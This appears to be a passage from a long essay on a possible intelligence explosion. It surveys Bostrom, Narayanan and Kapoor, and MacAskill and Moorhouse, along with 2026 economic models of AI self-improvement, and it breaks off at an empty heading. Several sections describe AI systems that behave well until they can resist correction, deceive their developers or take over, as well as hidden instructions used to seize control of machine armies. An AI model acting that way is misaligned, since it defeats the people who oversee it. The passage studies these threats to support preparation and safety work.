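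Early preparation is valuable even on these premises. If it lowered the starting risk from 50% to 20%, the best delay would shrink by almost nine years, during which more than 500 million people would die at the present rate. But in this version of the model people would launch at about 19% risk in both cases, so better preparation brings the launch forward without making it safer. An earlier paper, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), similarly suggests that selfish actors will accept larger risks than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

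Most of the criticism concerns Bostrom's moral premises. He counts only people alive now. If future generations also count, extinction is far worse than decades of delay, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He leaves that perspective for later work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls the result technically correct but nearly irrelevant to policy, and expects people to quote it as a general argument for speed. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the paper's moral view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

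Adding up years of life is questionable even for people alive today. In the simplest model, launching superintelligence is acceptable even with a 96% chance of killing everyone, because people would live so long in the other 4% of cases. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. When he allows for this reluctance, the optimal delay before launch gets longer, but usually not by much. Consent is another problem, because a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's life, and most people would have no part in the decision.

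Bostrom's argument also depends heavily on the premise that superintelligence would soon cure ageing. In slides on his earlier research, Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. For people who care little about risk, the answer is 33%. For more cautious people it is 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to their well-being. If AI also halves death rates, even cautious people should accept about 25%. Somebody who doubts the medical premise should therefore be much less impatient than Bostrom.

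He does not recommend a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to do it again, or the work might move to the military or to less careful countries. These objections to stopping AI development do not count against preparing tests and emergency plans while it continues.

### AI as a normal technology

Both calculations assume that superhuman AI is coming or could come soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

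Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a new AI method affects the world only after people have turned it into products and changed how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to become much more productive, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop, but developing them took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might improve its own methods without limit, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They say their argument would hold even if AI did improve itself this way, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from people using it.

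They also reject the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which machines climb a scale past mice and humans. They argue that what matters is power over the environment, which people have always increased with tools, so people working with AI should be able to keep up with AI in most fields. Their testable prediction is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

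Like Pinker, they doubt that anyone would put a machine that takes orders too literally in charge of anything important, because it would fail in minor jobs first. A system might instead behave well until it had power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

The record since then is mixed. AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters, but its small effect on the economy so far fits the normal-technology view. The argument is weakest when applied to AI research, because an AI company does not have to persuade hospitals or factories to change before it uses a better model to build the next one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The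 same would be true of an AI system that escaped human control. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a self-improvement loop will probably begin within two to ten years and produce systems to which these limits do not apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify the risks in advance, so they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. People responded to computer worms on the early internet by paying for reports of flaws, improving operating systems and distributing repairs faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. For AI, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own weaknesses. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that rivals match the leading models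 within months, so nonproliferation gains little time and fails completely once somebody gets around it.

Resilience also takes time to build, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at all this. A few months' delay would also help more than they suggest if hospitals used it to repair their systems. Resilience limits the damage from misuse and accidents, but it offers less protection against a system that can find new weaknesses faster than people can fix them.

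### What both camps would do now

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They agree that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. They also agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and that governments should protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand AI.

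They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of real-world data will limit self-improvement, but would want to know if it did not. In a passage quoted in the Asterisk essay, they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

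The agreement covers much of what Casper and colleagues had proposed and is fairly strong evidence that these measures are sensible whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. The joint forecasts have held up less well. The six expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical results in 2026.

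They still disagree about alignment research, which Kokotajlo's side considers essential because it expects other controls to fail against superhuman systems. Their policies also conflict over whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this because it spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but they concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Changing course is harder after publishing models than after imposing audits or reporting rules, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

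## What would have to be ready: the proposals of 2025

Audits and reporting rules, which both camps support, would help people notice an intelligence explosion, but they would not settle who may command an automated army or whether a company may own a mind that can suffer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people should work on such questions beforehand, because the answers may be hard to reverse and there will be little time to find them once the explosion starts. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress.

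MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some problems will arrive too early for aligned superhuman AI to solve, and that people will lose the chance to solve others. They are arguing against a common belief that everything depends on alignment. On that view, people either fail to align superhuman AI and lose control for good, or succeed and have it solve all their other problems.

### A century in a decade

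MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI systems do as much research as all human researchers, the world will probably make a century of technological progress in about ten years.

They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two training figures gives 13.5, which they round down to 10. They assume that a tenfold gain in training lets developers run ten times as many AI researchers of the same ability on the same hardware. Prices roughly support this, since the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in under three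 years. Combined with the 2.5-fold growth in computing power for running AI, this tenfold gain means AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

If AI systems did the work of ten million researchers, roughly the number of people who do research now, a year later they would do the work of 250 million. The number of human researchers would have risen to 10.4 million.

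More researchers do not bring proportionately more progress, because they duplicate one another's work and because new ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from economics:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. Ten times as much effort produces 5.6 times as much growth, and each doubling of technology cuts the growth from a given effort to about a fifth. For technology to advance ten times as fast as it does now, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years. In both of the paper's scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers, research effort grows far more than that.

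| Growth per year | Trend in early 2025 | Conservative scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5× | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | at least 25× | 5× | 25× |

Even fivefold annual growth compounds to about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model brings more than three hundred years of progress. The conservative scenario does not require runaway self-improvement, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rates about as likely as not. A reply in the comments on the paper's LessWrong copy adds that technological progress would speed up even if AI never became smarter than people, because there would be so much more AI.

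The 4% leaves out the better tools that human researchers get every year, so the comparison with them is somewhat unfair. The trends also depend on one another, because investors who saw algorithms stall would probably buy fewer computers. But the margin is so large that these corrections may not change the result. Whether AI will match human researchers at all matters more. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that it will, relying mainly on tests with short, well-defined tasks, which are a poor guide to whether AI can choose a research direction or run a long project. The mathematical results of 2026 have since made their assumption much more plausible in at least one field.

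Physical experiments are a bigger difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for them by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. But they use a formula in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that researchers soon finish whatever they can do in parallel and then mostly wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then speed up technological progress only about 13-fold, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Since ideas do get harder to find, they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

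In the main text they reply that simulations can replace some experiments, that AI could design the remaining ones much better, and that robots could eventually run many more of them. They also point out that a century of progress is an average across fields, so very fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. This last reply doesn't fully support their case, because most of the dangers they describe come from new weapons, robots and factories, which a century of progress in mathematics would not produce by itself. They did predict that progress would be uneven, as it has been so far.

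### Why institutions would fall behind

To show what such a pace would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

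Faster technological progress does not make people think faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings 15 days ahead. Even during the pandemic, its meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. If everything sped up equally, including thought, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the actual situation to a century of ordinary technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

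The Manhattan Project is an awkward example because much of its three years went into building huge plants to make uranium and plutonium, which a million extra physicists could not have finished in weeks. Institutions would probably fall furthest behind in areas where progress needs little besides thinking and computers, such as hacking and persuasion.

### The problems they expect

They list AI takeover but treat it briefly because others have written so much about it. Human feedback stops working once people cannot tell when a system is behaving badly, and a system that expects to be corrected might behave well until it has enough copies of itself, or enough control over other computers, to resist.

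People could use AI to take over as well. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can desert or refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of machines that obeys one person removes that check. Somebody who hid instructions in the machines while building them could seize the army from its commanders. Such a regime might also last much longer than earlier ones, which changed because rulers died and their successors believed different things. It could save a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its staff with copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this value lock-in, and point out that well-meaning people could cause it too, for example by writing a constitution for a world government that AI systems then enforce forever.

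Weapons would become cheaper and more plentiful. Cheap DNA synthesis would make it easier to engineer diseases. One insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in roughly one large aircraft hangar. If robots could build factories that build more robots, countries could multiply their nuclear arsenals. Even a defensive technology could lead to war, because a country whose rival is about to complete a reliable missile shield may prefer to attack while its own missiles can still get through.

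Companies may also create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them are conscious. Many customers want companions that seem to have feelings, so companies will build systems that act as if they do. But companies also have a reason to train them to deny that they can suffer, since a system with rights would be less profitable. Either way, a system's behaviour would be poor evidence of what, if anything, it feels. If each copy of a system were also given a vote, most of the power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest.

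The concern is that expanding into space could make a temporary lead permanent. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so industry elsewhere in the Solar System could eventually dwarf all industry on Earth. Whoever built it first could use its output to expand further, and come to dominate everyone else without attacking anyone.

AI could harm public reasoning by giving anyone the equivalent of a large team of lawyers and lobbyists to argue for any falsehood. People who know this may distrust all arguments, including good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse nonetheless expect AI to improve reasoning overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

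Their last category is problems that nobody has thought of. A careful forecaster in 1925 would have missed many of the century's main difficulties, and a list drawn up in 2025 is unlikely to be better. They put much of their effort into ways of making better decisions in general, because nobody can prepare directly for an unknown problem.

### What can be left to aligned superhuman AI

Someone could accept this whole list and still work only on alignment. If superhuman AI takes over, the other problems will not matter, and if it is aligned, it will solve them better than people can now. This argument is a stronger version of Hanson's advice to wait, because the better-informed successors would arrive within years instead of generations.

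MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for some problems. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, extra money for searching by hand is useful only until then, after which AI will do vastly more of the same work. They suggest two tests for whether a problem can wait:

1. Will it arrive before aligned superhuman AI can help with it?
2. Will some opportunity to deal with it disappear before then?

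If the answer to either question is yes, someone should start work now. By the first test, people obviously cannot leave alignment to aligned AI. Good's hope that the machine would explain how to control it had this flaw.

Nanotechnology can mostly wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind a form that would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. It could make medicines and computer chips, but also machines that copy themselves and have no natural enemies. They expect it late in an explosion, when superhuman AI should already be available to help, and they know of no important opportunity that will be lost by then. They still want a few people to learn the subject now, which is sensible because they may have the order wrong. If AI below the superhuman level made nanotechnology practical, the knowledge of those few people might be the only preparation.

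Preventing a seizure of power cannot wait, by either test. People who already run a government or an AI company start with money, authority and willing helpers, so the AI they would need to take over could be less capable than an AI that took over by itself. They could therefore succeed before superhuman AI exists. Nobody else could later use superhuman AI to restore the old balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it.

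The opportunities to prevent this also close early, because people agree to limits on power most readily when they do not know who will have it. The United States and China could each promise that, if it reaches superhuman AI first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer this to a race, because a guaranteed 20% of such enormous wealth is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the promise. Similarly, almost every American might agree today that no small group should control the government, but those who come to expect a place in such a group will resist any restriction.

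This opportunity could disappear well before anyone wins. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's benefit rises with the square root of its share. If each side thinks it has an even chance of winning, each will accept any guaranteed share above 25%, so many possible splits would satisfy both. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, both will demand at least 56%, and no deal is possible.

The winner would also have to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very challenging. They suggest that AI could help, perhaps by building the treaty's limits into both countries' automated forces in a way that each country can check. The two countries would then have to sign before they know who will win, and rely on technology that might not exist until later.

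Space is harder to classify. MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted early action because countries were likely to make major new agreements around 2027, and the last important treaty had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A year later, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* still recommended work on space, but much less confidently than its other proposals, because space may become important only late in an explosion. In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter carried a discussion of why SpaceX could soon give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country might use it to lock rivals out. If so, the time when no country knows who will lead in space may be nearly over. The two tests are sensible, but the answers depend on the order in which technologies arrive, which nobody knows in advance.

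Sometimes people have to act now to leave a problem for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being. People could then use superhuman AI to help them think about who should own the stars. Without an agreement, whoever launched first might decide the question.

### What they would do now

Even if a problem can wait, work today can affect how soon AI helps with it, how honest its advice is and who has access to it. Many of the proposals for 2025 are of this kind:

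- Build AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and advise officials, so that people already trust and use them when events speed up.
- Decide what AI systems should do in rare cases with high stakes, such as an order from a president that may violate the constitution, and write the answer into the rules that developers train them to follow.
- Let civil servants use the best AI systems for sensitive work, and train them to do it well.
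- Agree on a sign that an explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers.
- Organise those researchers to refuse work for companies or governments that cross agreed limits, while their employers still need them.
- Spread data centres and the main suppliers of computer chips across several democratic countries.
- Start research on what rights digital minds should have, and on rules for owning resources in space.

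By March 2026, Forethought had a list of eight projects that somebody could start immediately. It was most enthusiastic about an independent organisation to test whether AI systems have the character their developers promise. Another would look for back doors in AI models, which could reduce the danger of a coup. A third would make deals with AI systems that may be misaligned. The idea is that a system too weak to take over by itself might admit its misalignment in return for something it wants, before developers build a successor that could take over. The system would have to believe that people would keep the deal.

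MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this has little downside if no explosion comes, whereas waiting for certainty is like waiting to buy home insurance until smoke comes under the kitchen door. That argument is fair for most of the list but weaker for their proposals to slow an explosion down, such as compulsory safety tests before release, which could have a real downside if only some countries adopted them. Some measures would also make other problems worse. For example, combining all advanced AI development in one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but give a few people enormous power.

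The riskiest proposal is to start the explosion sooner. If developers find better algorithms now, fewer will be left for AI to discover later, so the fastest period should be less extreme. But nobody knows how capable AI has to be before self-improvement takes off, so an attempt to begin gently could set off the acceleration it was meant to soften. Fermi could approach the critical point of a nuclear reactor in small steps because he had a theory he could use to predict where it was, and AI developers have no such theory.

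### If takeover is likely, or no explosion comes

Most of these proposals are useful only if people remain in control. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that leading experts see the risk of AI takeover as substantial, but they do not try to show that anyone can align superhuman AI. A reader who thinks nobody can align it will see the other proposals as a distraction and will want an agreement not to build it. Their paper discusses slowing an explosion but does not consider a ban.

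The strength of this objection depends on how likely takeover is. Someone who sees a 60% chance of takeover should value work on space law or digital rights 40% as highly as someone who is sure that people will keep control. At a 90% chance, the figure is 10%. That is a good reason to put most effort into preventing takeover, but not necessarily all of it. Work against coups keeps more of its value, because people could seize power with AI well below the superhuman level, even if superhuman AI were banned.

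Most of the problems on the list could also arise without an explosion. A few companies already control the leading AI models, governments already use AI for surveillance, and armies already use cheap drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many such problems would come anyway, but say that an explosion makes them urgent. The case for preparing therefore depends less on an explosion, since rules against AI-assisted coups would be useful even if progress were as gradual as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Slower progress would give people more time to learn from their mistakes, but they couldn't count on superhuman AI to solve the problems they had put off.

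## What is known about the feedback loop in 2026

In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse rated runaway self-improvement about as likely as not. Economists have since worked out more precisely what the feedback loop would need to run away, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. Estimates still differ on whether progress would speed up or fade.

### The growth equation

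Ord begins his paper on the dynamics of the loop with the equation that most recent models share:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

*A* measures AI capability, usually as how much work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly a better AI system helps improve the next one.

If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of improvement, so *A* keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If *r* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate falls. For example, if *r* is 0.5 and capability is at first tripling each year, its growth rate halves in 1.8 years. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and in the equation *A* becomes infinite in a finite time.

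Suppose again that capability triples each year at first. If *r* is above 1, progress will be ten times as fast after 0.9/((*r* − 1) ln 3) years. The reciprocal of the growth rate starts at 1/ln 3 and falls by *r* − 1 each year, and progress is ten times as fast once that reciprocal has lost nine-tenths of its value.

| *r* | Years until progress is ten times faster | Total rise in *A* by then |
|---|---|---|
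| 1.2 | 4.1 | 100,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 100-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 13-fold |

The last column matters because *A* cannot rise forever. With an *r* of 1.2, *A* must improve 100,000-fold before the pace rises tenfold, so any lower ceiling would end the acceleration first. With an *r* of 1.9, a 13-fold improvement is enough to raise the pace tenfold.

Economists usually split *r* into two parts. They write the speed of improvement as *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is research effort. The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps after allowing for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Many economists therefore use the ratio λ/β instead, which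 they call the returns to research effort and also write as *r*. The exponent and the ratio cross 1 at the same point and are nearly equal when β is close to 1, as it is in the estimates below.

### How large *r* is

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio, *r*, for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. If efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and took efficiency gains from earlier estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen.

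Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues give the ranges that Ho and Whitfill consider 90% likely. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and assume that efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, which is faster than tripling each year. Under these assumptions, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

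The data are poor. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's models, which owe much to work on computer vision. The results give one average growth rate for each field instead of yearly measurements. The average λ is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. Computing power also grew rapidly in those years and may have produced some of the progress they credit to research, which would make the true *r* lower than estimated. But most estimates ignore improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise *r*.

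Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without using papers. At OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT, computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85, while the efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1. Computing power takes about two-thirds of the research budget, so the combined inputs grew at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

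### Whether experiments would hold it back

Researchers need computers to run experiments, but the higher estimates assume that adding AI researchers is enough. Ho and Whitfill calculate that *r* should be only a third as large if computers account for two-thirds of the budget and thinking can partly make up for a shortage of them. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 then falls to 0.4–0.6, and progress fades.

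The strength of the feedback loop depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from what AI companies buy. When chips become cheaper relative to salaries, a company will buy much more computing power per employee if it can easily substitute one for the other, but not if it needs both in fixed proportions. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

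In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is 2.58. Anything above 1 means that each input can largely replace the other, which leaves an explosion possible. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest AI systems, which become more expensive as the systems grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of thinking makes up for a missing experiment. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. If they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

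They do not know which model is right. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, cites another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second result could be badly distorted.

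Some evidence favours the second model. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that a University of Chicago team found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and check. However, Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that past algorithms reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, which suggests that the loop could ease its own computing bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this does not help, because the same algorithms also make the largest systems more powerful, and an experiment close to their size still takes as large a share of the company's computers.

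A bottleneck can also leave room for a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes a calculation in which thinking and computing power are mild complements, meaning that each is of limited use without more of the other. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold at most. A year's progress would take 12 days, which is an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

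### Data and the tasks that AI cannot yet do

Chan and colleagues report that text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Companies increasingly have their models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This works well where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

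The loop could therefore accelerate in some skills and not in others, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI systems might become far better at making algorithms efficient but improve only slowly at work that nobody can score automatically. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, the loop depends on whether AI systems can produce better data for later systems, for example by filtering text or writing practice problems.

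Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI for a long time. In the standard equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace a genius, so it represents such tasks poorly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work they do on those tasks with a given computer. Improving efficiency alone eventually limits progress to the pace of the tasks left to humans, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. A self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 on both.

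Tadepalli estimates capability using the "time horizon" measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months.

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

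When Tadepalli ran the model many times with the uncertain values drawn at random, an explosion followed in 49% of runs. This isn't an estimate of the real-world chance of an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. A shortage of computing power for either might prevent an explosion. The model also holds the number of chips fixed, although companies keep buying more.

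Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations' results, more than knowing all the other quantities together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate listed by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

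### Why each round takes time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model several times before they train a new one, but nobody knows how much they can gain this way. The growth equation leaves out the delay because it treats improvement as continuous.

In August 2026 Ord analysed progress that comes in rounds, each leading from one AI system to an improved successor. He calls the length of a round the generation time. He proved that capability can become infinite in finite time only if it rises without limit over the rounds and the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and 52 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

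The generation time also has to shrink quickly. Halving it each round is enough, as in Chalmers's example of computers that double their own speed. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length eventually exceeds any number of years.

Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on the generation time, because quick changes to the software around a model soon reach their limits if the model itself stays the same. He therefore expects unlimited growth to be harder to achieve than the economists' models suggest. Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose, for illustration, that each round raises capability by half, the first round takes six months, and each later round is 20% shorter than the last until they reach a floor of one month. Capability would rise 2.25-fold a year at first and about 130-fold a year once the rounds reached the floor,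 after about two years, which is finite but too fast for any government to keep up with.

In Ord's picture, progress would speed up while AI systems shortened the rounds, continue at a steady machine pace once they could shorten them no further, and finally level off. He adds that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data whether growth is heading for infinity. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could continue in the same pattern forever without capability becoming infinite, even though it looks like the start of a runaway. Some measures are also misleading. For example, METR's time horizon could become infinite just because a system had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

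Ord thinks the loop probably will not cause an explosion, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a July 2026 interview. One reason is that writing code may not be the bottleneck in AI research. Researchers also choose which experiments to run, recognise the important conceptual problems and invent new designs, and he had not seen AI systems do these things. Even if they learned to, progress might level off as the systems became more complex or approached fundamental limits.

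But he finds an explosion credible. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that AI research might turn out to be mainly "hill climbing", which means making small changes to current designs and keeping the ones that help. In that case "there could be really explosive growth", and he could not rule out its happening within nine months.

AI's results in mathematics since then make his doubts about creativity somewhat less convincing. But people posed the problems, and choosing what to work on is one of the abilities he had in mind. Anthropic has compared AI systems with its own researchers at making research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

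### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop could keep speeding up AI progress with no more people and no more computers. They multiply three quantities:

- how much efficiency rises when research effort rises;
- how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable;
- how much more capable AI systems become when efficiency rises.

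The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three responses is above 1: efficiency to research effort, capability to efficiency, and research productivity to capability. The first is set at 1 because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI systems must then make research about 15% more productive for every point they gain on the index.

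Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

The engineers probably overestimated, too. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. However, 9% is an average over a period in which the effect of each point seems to have grown, so the latest figure may be higher. The threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research were 1.5, the middle of Ho and Whitfill's range, instead of 1, each point would have to add only about 10%, and the loop would already be close. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop that is already running: better AI systems bring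 in revenue, which companies spend on more chips.

### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic has published the most specific figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. An October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, puts the share at more than 90% for September. This measure leaves out the time people spend deciding what to build and checking the result, and it counts routine code the same as a difficult new algorithm. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but AI systems can easily write long programs, so this doesn't mean the engineers made eight times as much progress.

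The share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision is closer to the input the models require. Anthropic puts it at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. The company explains in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it relied on its own AI systems to rate how much of the work AI had done. The figure also does not show how much faster research became. If AI systems did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

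OpenAI's account is vaguer. The company reports that it uses AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company", including agents that help train, evaluate and secure future models, but it doesn't say in this account what share of the work AI does. In July 2026 it added that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, we can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The figure also measures how much computing power the agents use, not what they achieve. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

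### What researchers expect

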